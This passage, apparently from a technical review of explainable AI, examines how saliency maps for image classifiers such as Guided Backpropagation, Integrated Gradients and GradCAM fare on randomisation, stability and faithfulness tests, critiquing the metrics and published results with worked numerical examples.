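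In residual networks, skip connections carry activations past a randomised layer. When the researchers randomised one convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their earlier values. A faithful map should also stay similar, because the network's behaviour has stayed similar.

These arguments justify some similarity, but not a map that hardly changes. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that randomising just the output layer reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to chance. The lower layers still determine which pixels can matter, but the pixels that favour a given class have changed. The arguments also don't apply once every layer is random, as in the X-ray example.

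### When noise counts as sensitivity

A second objection from Binder and colleagues concerns the similarity measures. Structural similarity is a product of two factors, one of which is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If the covariance can't be negative, this factor is smallest when it is zero. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get the best possible score. The same is true of rank correlation and, after normalisation, of mean squared error.

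Noise can also hide a complete lack of sensitivity. Suppose a method's map consists of a fixed picture with variance 1, which never depends on the weights, plus independent noise with variance 9. The correlation between its maps before and after randomisation is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, so the method appears to pass the test. This weakens comparisons between the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, because only the plain gradient is grainy. Binder and colleagues recommend using the tests only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods that pass. They were prompted by a conflict with occlusion tests, in which Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

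Hedström and colleagues revised the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in two ways. The first, Smooth MPRT, averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. In the example above, if the noise in the maps is independent from copy to copy, averaging reduces its variance to 0.18 and raises the correlation to 0.85, making the fixed picture visible.

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, smoothing made gradient-based maps look less sensitive to randomisation and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation maps. But the largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this noise seems to explain only a small part of the difference. The graininess of a plain gradient is also part of the network's true derivative, so it isn't obvious that a test should remove it. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge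 this problem.

Their other version, Efficient MPRT, randomises all the layers at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the pixel scores. The entropy is zero if all scores fall into one bin and highest if they are spread evenly. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this measure, the reverse of the original finding. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

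This ranking is weak evidence for Guided Backpropagation, because a histogram ignores where the scores are. If randomisation changes a four-pixel map from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), all the importance moves to another pixel, but the entropy is unchanged and the method scores zero. The plain gradient may do poorly because a trained network's gradient already looks like noise, so its complexity can't rise much even if every pixel's score changes.

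Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests were by checking whether their results held up under minor perturbations and changed under disruptive ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the revised ones between 0.53 and 0.74. The original test was never the best in 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were small.

### Tests of explanation variance

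Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye extended the tests from single maps to explanation variance. They reasoned that a network should give less certain explanations once it has lost information, so the standard deviation across random passes or ensemble members should rise as more layers are randomised, and should be higher after training on shuffled labels. Their weight test randomises the layers nearest the input first, unlike Adebayo and colleagues' main test.

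On CIFAR-10, they used a small convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout. They didn't measure whether the standard deviation rose. Instead, they computed the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, separately for the mean and the standard deviation. For shuffled labels, the similarities were:

| Method | Mean map | Standard deviation map |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.252 | 0.510 |
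| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 |

When they randomised the weights, the similarity of the mean guided map fell to about 0.1. They counted both methods as passing both tests.

A fall in similarity doesn't imply a rise in variance. If the standard deviations of two pixels change from (1, 2) to (0.2, 0.1), the maps are less alike, but the explanations vary less. Something like this may have happened with Integrated Gradients, whose mean and standard deviation maps both became almost blank in the published example as more weights were randomised. Unless the display hides a change of scale, its variance fell, which is a failure by the stated criterion. The shuffled-label figures also lack the control described above, so they may partly reflect retraining.

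For the California Housing data, they compared the standard deviations directly:

| | Guided Backpropagation, random weights | Guided Backpropagation, shuffled labels | LIME, random weights | LIME, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| DropConnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Flipout | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

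Guided Backpropagation passed five of its ten tests across the two datasets. The paper concludes that dropout and ensembles always pass, but its results show that dropout did not. Ensembles may do better because their members differ in every layer. In the housing network, the researchers applied the other three techniques only to the last layer, so the spread they measured left out any uncertainty about the earlier layers.

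The raw standard deviation also depends on the size of the random weights. In a ReLU network without biases, replacing one layer's weights with random ones a tenth as large will typically make the maps, and their standard deviation, about ten times smaller. The network then fails the test even though its explanations are no more certain. Much larger random weights would make almost any method pass. The coefficient of variation avoids this problem where the scores are all positive, and the signal-to-noise ratio that Woerl and colleagues used would also avoid it.

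Even with a better measure, variance does not necessarily rise when a network loses information. In the untrained one-layer networks analysed earlier, the guided map of nine equally bright pixels had a coefficient of variation of only 0.30 with 1,000 hidden units. The same formula gives about 3.1 for a layer with eight units and eight equal inputs, which is about the size of the housing network's layers. Guided Backpropagation may therefore pass the variance test on a very small network and fail it on a wide one.

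### Why the results for Guided Backpropagation conflict

Adebayo and colleagues found that guided maps hardly changed, while Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye found that the maps' similarity to the originals fell to about 0.1. The order of randomisation could explain much of this difference. A map that depends mainly on the early layers changes immediately if randomisation starts at the input, but only late if it starts at the output.

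The three-unit network from the opening section shows the effect. Its guided map at (2, 1) is (2, 2). Suppose the random output weights for units A, B and C are 4, −1 and 2, and the random input weights are (−1, 3), (2, −1) and (−1, −1). The table gives the guided map at each step and its cosine similarity to the original map.

| Layers randomised | Starting at the output | Starting at the input |
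|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2), 1 | (2, 2), 1 |
| One | (4, 4), 1 | (−2, 6), 0.45 |
| Both | (−4, 12), 0.45 | (−4, 12), 0.45 |

Hedström and colleagues tested the order of randomisation directly on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Every method's map changed more when they started at the input, and the gaps between methods narrowed. Guided Backpropagation had seemed almost unaffected when they started at the output, but it changed clearly when they started at the input. The ranking changed only slightly, and Guided Backpropagation remained among the less sensitive methods. Nie and colleagues' experiment also fits this account, since random weights in the first convolutional layer blurred the guided map but random weights in the last group of layers did not.

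But the order in which layers are randomised can't be the whole explanation. Both procedures end with a fully random network, as in the last row of the table, so their final similarities should agree. Yet Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in guided maps even when the whole network was random. They also reported that guided maps stayed almost the same whichever single layer they randomised, which conflicts with the idea that the maps depend heavily on the first layers.

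Network width may explain some of the remaining difference. A random network gives a clean copy of the image if it is wide but a noisy one if it is narrow, and the guided maps in the CIFAR-10 example did become noisier. But Adebayo and colleagues used small networks too, so this is only a conjecture. Differences in how the researchers normalised the maps and drew the random weights could also matter.

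A researcher could test these explanations with a single deep ensemble by randomising every member from the output down and then from the input up. At each step, they would record the similarity to the original maps and the signal-to-noise ratio across members, for both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation. If the order of randomisation is the cause, the two similarity curves for Guided Backpropagation should separate in the middle and meet at the end. If width matters, the final similarity should be higher for wider networks.

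### What a pass or a failure establishes

A saliency map that doesn't depend on the network can't be faithful to it, so sensitivity to the network is necessary, but it isn't sufficient. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and print its output as a saliency map. Every network would get a different map, so the method would pass any test based on similarity, but the maps would contain no usable information about what the network depends on.

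Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree, so every method passed when any change was enough. This is a much lower standard than that of Adebayo and colleagues, who expected a substantial change. A guided map that changes only slightly when the output layer is randomised would be of little use to an engineer looking for an error in that layer.

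Failing the randomisation test is informative only if the correct explanation should have changed. Yona and Greenfeld's tasks meet this condition because the relevant part of each image is known, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on their published examples. Its failure on Inception v3 therefore doesn't prove that it is always insensitive to the weights. But when guided maps agree across retrained networks on ordinary photographs, the agreement can't be attributed to what the networks learned unless randomising their weights weakens it.

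## Does a stable explanation score better on faithfulness tests?

An edge detector's output is perfectly stable but reveals nothing about the network, so stability can't guarantee faithfulness. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) similarly note that a constant explanation changes least when the image changes slightly, but may be meaningless.

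Extreme instability, on the other hand, does imply error. Suppose brightening the same patch raises the class score by about 1 in two nearly identical images, but one image's map predicts a rise of 5 and the other's predicts a fall of 3. The two predictions differ by 8, so at least one must be badly wrong. Yeh and colleagues derive a general version of this argument. It also applies to retrained networks. If a method's maps vary much more or much less than the correct ones, some of them must be wrong. The correct scores are usually unknown, so researchers change the image and check whether the network responds as the map predicts.

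### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues subtract a random change $I$ from the image $x$ and compare the actual fall in the network's output $f$ with the fall that the map $\Phi$ predicts:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^T\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\right)^2\right].$$

The prediction, $I^T\Phi$, multiplies each pixel's change by its score and adds up the results. An infidelity of zero means that the map predicts every change perfectly. For stability under small input changes, they use max-sensitivity, the largest distance between the map of $x$ and the map of any image within a radius $r$:

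$$\max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \leq r} \lVert \Phi(y) - \Phi(x) \rVert.$$

In the three-unit network from the opening section, the plain gradient at (2, 1) is (−1, 5) and the guided map is (2, 2). They predict the following falls in output:

| Change to the input | Actual fall in output | Plain gradient's prediction | Guided map's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower $x_1$ by 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
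| Set $x_1$ to 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Set $x_2$ to 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Set both to 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The guided map is stable across the two networks, but it is less faithful than the plain gradient to both. If the three removals are equally likely, the infidelity in the original network is 1.3 for the plain gradient and 11.3 for the guided map. In the retrained network, where unit B's weight is −5, the guided map is still (2, 2), but its infidelity rises to 28.7, compared with 5.3 for the new plain gradient.

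The best map depends on which input changes the test uses. For tiny changes to single pixels, the best map is the plain gradient, but for setting one input at a time to zero in the first network, it is (0, 5). Yeh and colleagues show that several existing methods, including the plain gradient, occlusion and SHAP, each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes, in some cases after multiplication by the input. They give no such choice for Guided Backpropagation.

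### When smoothing improves both

Averaging a map over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, tends to lower its sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues also proved that the smoothed map's infidelity is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the original map's average infidelity at nearby images. Here $C_1$ measures how much the network's response to a change varies between nearby images, relative to the map's errors. $C_2$ is between 0 and 1, and is small if those errors cancel when averaged. They state the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$, but the bound becomes negative above ¼, so it can only hold below that value.

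Smoothing therefore improves faithfulness when a map errs in opposite directions at neighbouring images. For example, the slope of the earlier function $x + 0.1\sin(20\pi x)$ swings above and below an average of 1. If a map instead overstates the slope by 3 at every image, averaging may steady the map but doesn't reduce the error.

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on three datasets. The maps in the table are multiplied by the image, and the test changes each image by removing random squares. Each cell gives the value before and after smoothing.

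| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, sensitivity | 0.56 → 0.28 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 1.16 → 0.59 |
| Plain gradient, infidelity | 2.38 → 1.89 | 15.99 → 13.94 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, sensitivity | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients, infidelity | 1.88 → 1.72 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Guided Backpropagation, sensitivity | 0.58 → 0.29 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 1.09 → 0.41 |
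| Guided Backpropagation, infidelity | 2.38 → 1.88 | 15.99 → 13.93 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" concludes that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset, but two of the values didn't change. On CIFAR-10, smoothing made the plain gradient more faithful but no less sensitive. On ImageNet, it reduced Guided Backpropagation's sensitivity by 62% but left its infidelity the same. This may be because a guided map partly copies the image, and averaging the maps of slightly noisy versions of the image still gives a partial copy.

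Before smoothing, Guided Backpropagation was about as sensitive to input changes as the plain gradient on all three datasets, and it had lower infidelity only on ImageNet. The nearly equal values of 15.99 and 16.03 on CIFAR-10 may also mean that none of the three methods predicted much of the change in output. A blank map's infidelity is the average squared change in output, so three very different maps would have similar values if they all did little better than a blank one.

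In another experiment, Yeh and colleagues put pictures of birds and frogs next to captions. They trained one classifier that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption, so they knew which half of the image each one used. Sixteen people then judged from saliency maps which half the classifier had used. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
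| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map that minimises infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Smoothing lowered infidelity considerably, but people still did no better than chance with the smoothed maps. The map that minimised infidelity did help, but the researchers had built it to predict the effect of removing exactly one half of the image, which was what participants had to judge. The result supports matching the image changes to the question participants must answer more than it supports low infidelity in general.

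### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes pixels from an image in order of importance according to the saliency map, and records the class score after each step. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, so a map that puts the important pixels first has a low score. The insertion test starts from a blank, blurred or noisy image and restores the pixels in the same order. For this test, a high score is good.

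Suppose three pixels contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to a class score of 1. Removing them in that order leaves scores of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which gives a deletion score of 0.40. The reverse order gives 0.60. The corresponding insertion scores are 0.60 and 0.40, and a random order averages 0.50 on both tests. If the two tests use the same replacement pixels, insertion minus deletion averages zero for a random order, so the difference can serve as a rough overall score.

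Insertion and deletion tests can legitimately disagree. If a network's score is the larger of two equal pixels, restoring either one gives the full score, but removing only one changes nothing. A map can therefore get a high insertion score by ranking enough evidence for the class near the top, but a low deletion score requires it to rank all the alternatives there too.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro ran both tests for each class, ranking pixels by the mean map and then by the standard deviation map. Averaging their CIFAR-10 scores for the mean maps over the ten classes gives:

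| | Insertion, Guided Backpropagation | Insertion, Integrated Gradients | Deletion, Guided Backpropagation | Deletion, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.537 | 0.547 | 0.554 | 0.606 |
| Dropout | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.320 | 0.368 |
| DropConnect | 0.585 | 0.594 | 0.310 | 0.365 |
| Flipout | 0.586 | 0.598 | 0.301 | 0.334 |

Guided Backpropagation did better on deletion and Integrated Gradients did better on insertion under all four training methods. Insertion minus deletion favours Guided Backpropagation in every case, by 0.02 to 0.05. On FER+, a facial expression dataset, the same difference favours Integrated Gradients in every case, although three of the four gaps are under 0.02. With the FER+ ensembles, Guided Backpropagation scored 0.296 on insertion and 0.333 on deletion, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.343 and 0.364. The method that Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro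 found more stable on both datasets was therefore not consistently more faithful.

For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, the only row with separately trained networks, insertion minus deletion is slightly negative for both methods. Taken at face value, this result means neither ranking was better than a random order. The comparison isn't exact, because the insertion test started from noise and the preprint doesn't specify what replaced the deleted pixels. Running both tests with a random order and an edge detector would have provided useful baselines.

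Airplanes are a large exception to the averages. For them, Integrated Gradients did better on both tests under all four training methods. With the ensemble, its insertion score was 0.43, against 0.34 for Guided Backpropagation, and its deletion score was 0.62, against 0.69. Without airplanes, the two methods have practically the same insertion score for the ensemble. The airplane results could arise if the classifier recognises airplanes partly by the sky, because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can give high scores to a smooth, bright background, while Guided Backpropagation mostly marks outlines.

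Comparisons between classes are harder to interpret. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that frogs generally had the best explanations and dogs the worst, and cite both tests as support. But for the guided ensemble, dogs had the best deletion score of the ten classes (0.41) and frogs had the second worst (0.65). Frogs did have the highest insertion score (0.86), but they would score high on both tests if the network tended to label damaged images as frogs, whatever the quality of the maps.

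### Does a low standard deviation mean confidence?

Ranking pixels by the standard deviation of the guided maps worked about as well as ranking them by the mean. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, the average deletion score was 0.540 with the standard deviation and 0.554 with the mean. Under the other three training methods, the two deletion scores differed by at most 0.003, though the insertion score was slightly worse with the standard deviation.

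This is consistent with a standard deviation that grows with the score, as in the truck images discussed earlier. Suppose one pixel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The first pixel ranks higher on both statistics, but the two pixels have the same coefficient of variation, 0.3. A dark area in the standard deviation map may therefore mark pixels with little influence rather than pixels whose importance is certain.

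For Integrated Gradients, ranking by the standard deviation improved the ensemble's deletion score more clearly, from 0.606 to 0.571. Positive and negative scores from different networks cancel in the mean map but not in the standard deviation map, which could explain the improvement.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro did not run either test on the coefficient of variation, though doing so would have checked their interpretation more directly. If a low coefficient marks the features that influenced the prediction, then among pixels with similar means, removing those with the lowest coefficients first should lower the class score fastest.

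### The pixels that replace the removed ones

Deletion tests have to replace the removed pixels, and the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement matters for a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. They replaced patches with extreme black or white values or with the darkest value in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the image unchanged and removes the patch from the transformer's computation.

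| Deletion score | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of GradCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, GradCAM was hardly better than a random order and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, both were clearly better. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the similar results with black patches to the network never having seen such images in training. All three scores with black patches are close to one third, the probability that a uniform guess gives each class, so the patches may have ruined the prediction wherever they were.

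They also averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes, so that each scan had one map regardless of the prediction. Under attention masking, GradCAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475 but was still better than the random order's 0.512. A map can therefore beat a random order without distinguishing between classes. This matters for guided maps because they depend so little on the class.

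The replacement can reverse a ranking. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four networks to classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They used GradCAM for three of the networks and Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, for ViT-Tiny, a small transformer.

| Deletion score | Removed pixels set to zero | Removed pixels blurred |
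|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, GradCAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, GradCAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, GradCAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention Rollout was by far the best when removed pixels were set to zero and second worst when they were blurred. Zero means background in a wafer map, so Jia and colleagues consider zeroing the more natural way to remove a defect. Blurring may leave enough of a compact defect for the network to recognise it.

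A test can also favour a method that alters images the same way the test does. RISE, for example, hides random parts of an image behind dark masks, then averages the masks, weighting each by the class score the network gives the masked image. On the wafers it scored between 0.09 and 0.13 with zero replacement, better than any other map. On photographs of industrial products, however, GradCAM had a better deletion score than RISE for all three networks on which Jia and colleagues used GradCAM.

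### Retraining and other remedies

Hooker and colleagues proposed a benchmark called ROAR, which avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images. They removed the highest-ranked pixels, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. If those pixels were important, the new network should be much less accurate. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several saliency methods did about as well as a random ranking in this test.

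Retraining has its own drawback, because the new network isn't the one the map explains. The earlier network computes $y = x_1$ on data where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. If $x_1$ is removed, a new network can use $x_2$ without losing accuracy, so the correct map, (1, 0), gets a poor score. ROAR therefore measures which pixels hold information that is available nowhere else in the image, which depends more on the data than on the particular network.

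Poolpol and colleagues add that fixed replacement values can distort the results. For example, if a guided map traces the outline of a truck and the test turns those pixels grey, the outline remains visible as a grey line. A retrained network could learn to recognise trucks from that line, so its accuracy would remain high even if the original pixels had been essential. This problem led later researchers to develop ROAD, a test whose altered images stay closer to real ones.

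Some tests multiply the image by the map and measure how much the class score falls. A map that is 1 everywhere except at one corner pixel leaves the image almost unchanged, so it gets a nearly perfect score. This map, known as Fake-CAM, is almost constant, so it is also perfectly stable. Deletion and insertion tests would expose it, because nearly all its pixels are tied and their order would be arbitrary.

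*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) cites checks by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that faithfulness metrics have high variance, depend on the replacement value and are inconsistent. A small difference between two methods on a single metric, such as the insertion scores of 0.537 and 0.547, is therefore weak evidence that one is more faithful.

### Rewarding stability only where networks agree

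If two networks make different predictions for an image, identical explanations are suspicious. Fel and colleagues used this idea to design two stability measures. They split the training data into five parts and trained five networks, each leaving out a different part. For every image, they compared the saliency map of the network that hadn't trained on it with the maps of the other four. The distance between two maps was one minus the absolute value of their rank correlation.

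Their first measure, MeGe, uses only pairs of networks that both classified the image correctly. With $\bar\delta$ as the average distance between the maps of such pairs,

$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar\delta}.$$

An edge detector gets a perfect MeGe of 1 because its output does not depend on the network. The other measure, ReCo, also uses pairs in which exactly one network was correct. It measures how well a single threshold separates the distances between maps in those pairs from the distances in pairs where both networks were correct. ReCo is high if maps are similar when both networks are right and different when only one is. An edge detector's distances are all zero, so no threshold can separate the two groups and its ReCo should be 0.

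With this distance, the printed definitions don't allow $\bar\delta$ above 1 or MeGe below 0.5, but several published MeGe values are below 0.5. The printed formula for ReCo divides by the number of distances on one side of the threshold instead of by the size of each group. Suppose 800 of 1,000 distances come from pairs where both members were correct, and the largest distance does not. A threshold just below the largest distance then gives a ReCo of about 0.80, however mixed the other distances are. The published ReCo values go as low as 0.02, so the code may have used a more standard formula.

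The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Fidelity is the correlation between the total saliency score of a random 15% of the pixels and the fall in class score when those pixels are set to zero. The last column is for 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs for two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between those inputs.

| | Fidelity | MeGe | ReCo | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
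| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Plain gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| GradCAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The plain gradient's ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.81 when Fel and colleagues replaced their ResNet-18 networks with 1-Lipschitz ones of similar accuracy, so this kind of stability depends heavily on the network. The 1-Lipschitz networks also had a different and much smaller architecture, so the Lipschitz constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

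MeGe and ReCo also partly measure the quality of the network. When the researchers added noise to the weights or trained on some wrong labels, both measures fell, while fidelity on ImageNet hardly changed. They present this lack of change as a limitation of fidelity, but it is the right behaviour for auditing a classifier, because a faithful map of a bad network should describe that network accurately.

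ReCo can also penalise a correct map, because two networks may rely on almost the same evidence and still predict different classes when an image lies close to the decision boundary. Even so, ReCo would be a useful test for Guided Backpropagation, which wasn't among the seven methods. Guided Backpropagation's maps differ little between classes, so its ReCo would probably be low even if its MeGe were high.

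### Comparing stability and faithfulness across methods

In the published CIFAR-10 figures, the rank correlation between stability (measured by MeGe) and fidelity is 0.57 across the seven methods. With so few methods, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. It also depends on GradCAM, GradCAM++ and RISE, which produce coarse maps and have much higher fidelity than the others. Among the remaining four methods, the correlation is −0.6. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are the two most stable of the four and the two least faithful, and Fel and colleagues suggest that multiplying by the input makes these two methods' maps look alike.

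ReCo's rank correlation with fidelity is much higher, about 0.95. This suggests that differences between the maps of disagreeing networks are more informative than similarity alone, but seven methods on one dataset are too few to establish it.

Two other comparisons measure stability under small input changes rather than under retraining. For the four methods that Muzellec and colleagues tested on ResNet50 before filtering, the rank correlation between this stability and the faithfulness score is exactly zero. It is also exactly zero between the average stability and deletion scores of the four wafer networks. Correlations over four items are very imprecise, but neither comparison suggests that stability is a good substitute for a faithfulness test.

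In the wafer experiment, DenseNet121 had the highest median stability, about 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical maps, but the worst deletion score with zero replacement. Jia and colleagues measured stability by rotating each wafer, shifting it or adding noise, then comparing the maps from before and after. A map that always highlighted the same corner would therefore score higher than one that correctly moved with the defect. ResNet18's GradCAM maps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left of every wafer, and DenseNet121's were also largely independent of the input. Such maps could appear reliable in repeated tests without helping an engineer locate the defect.
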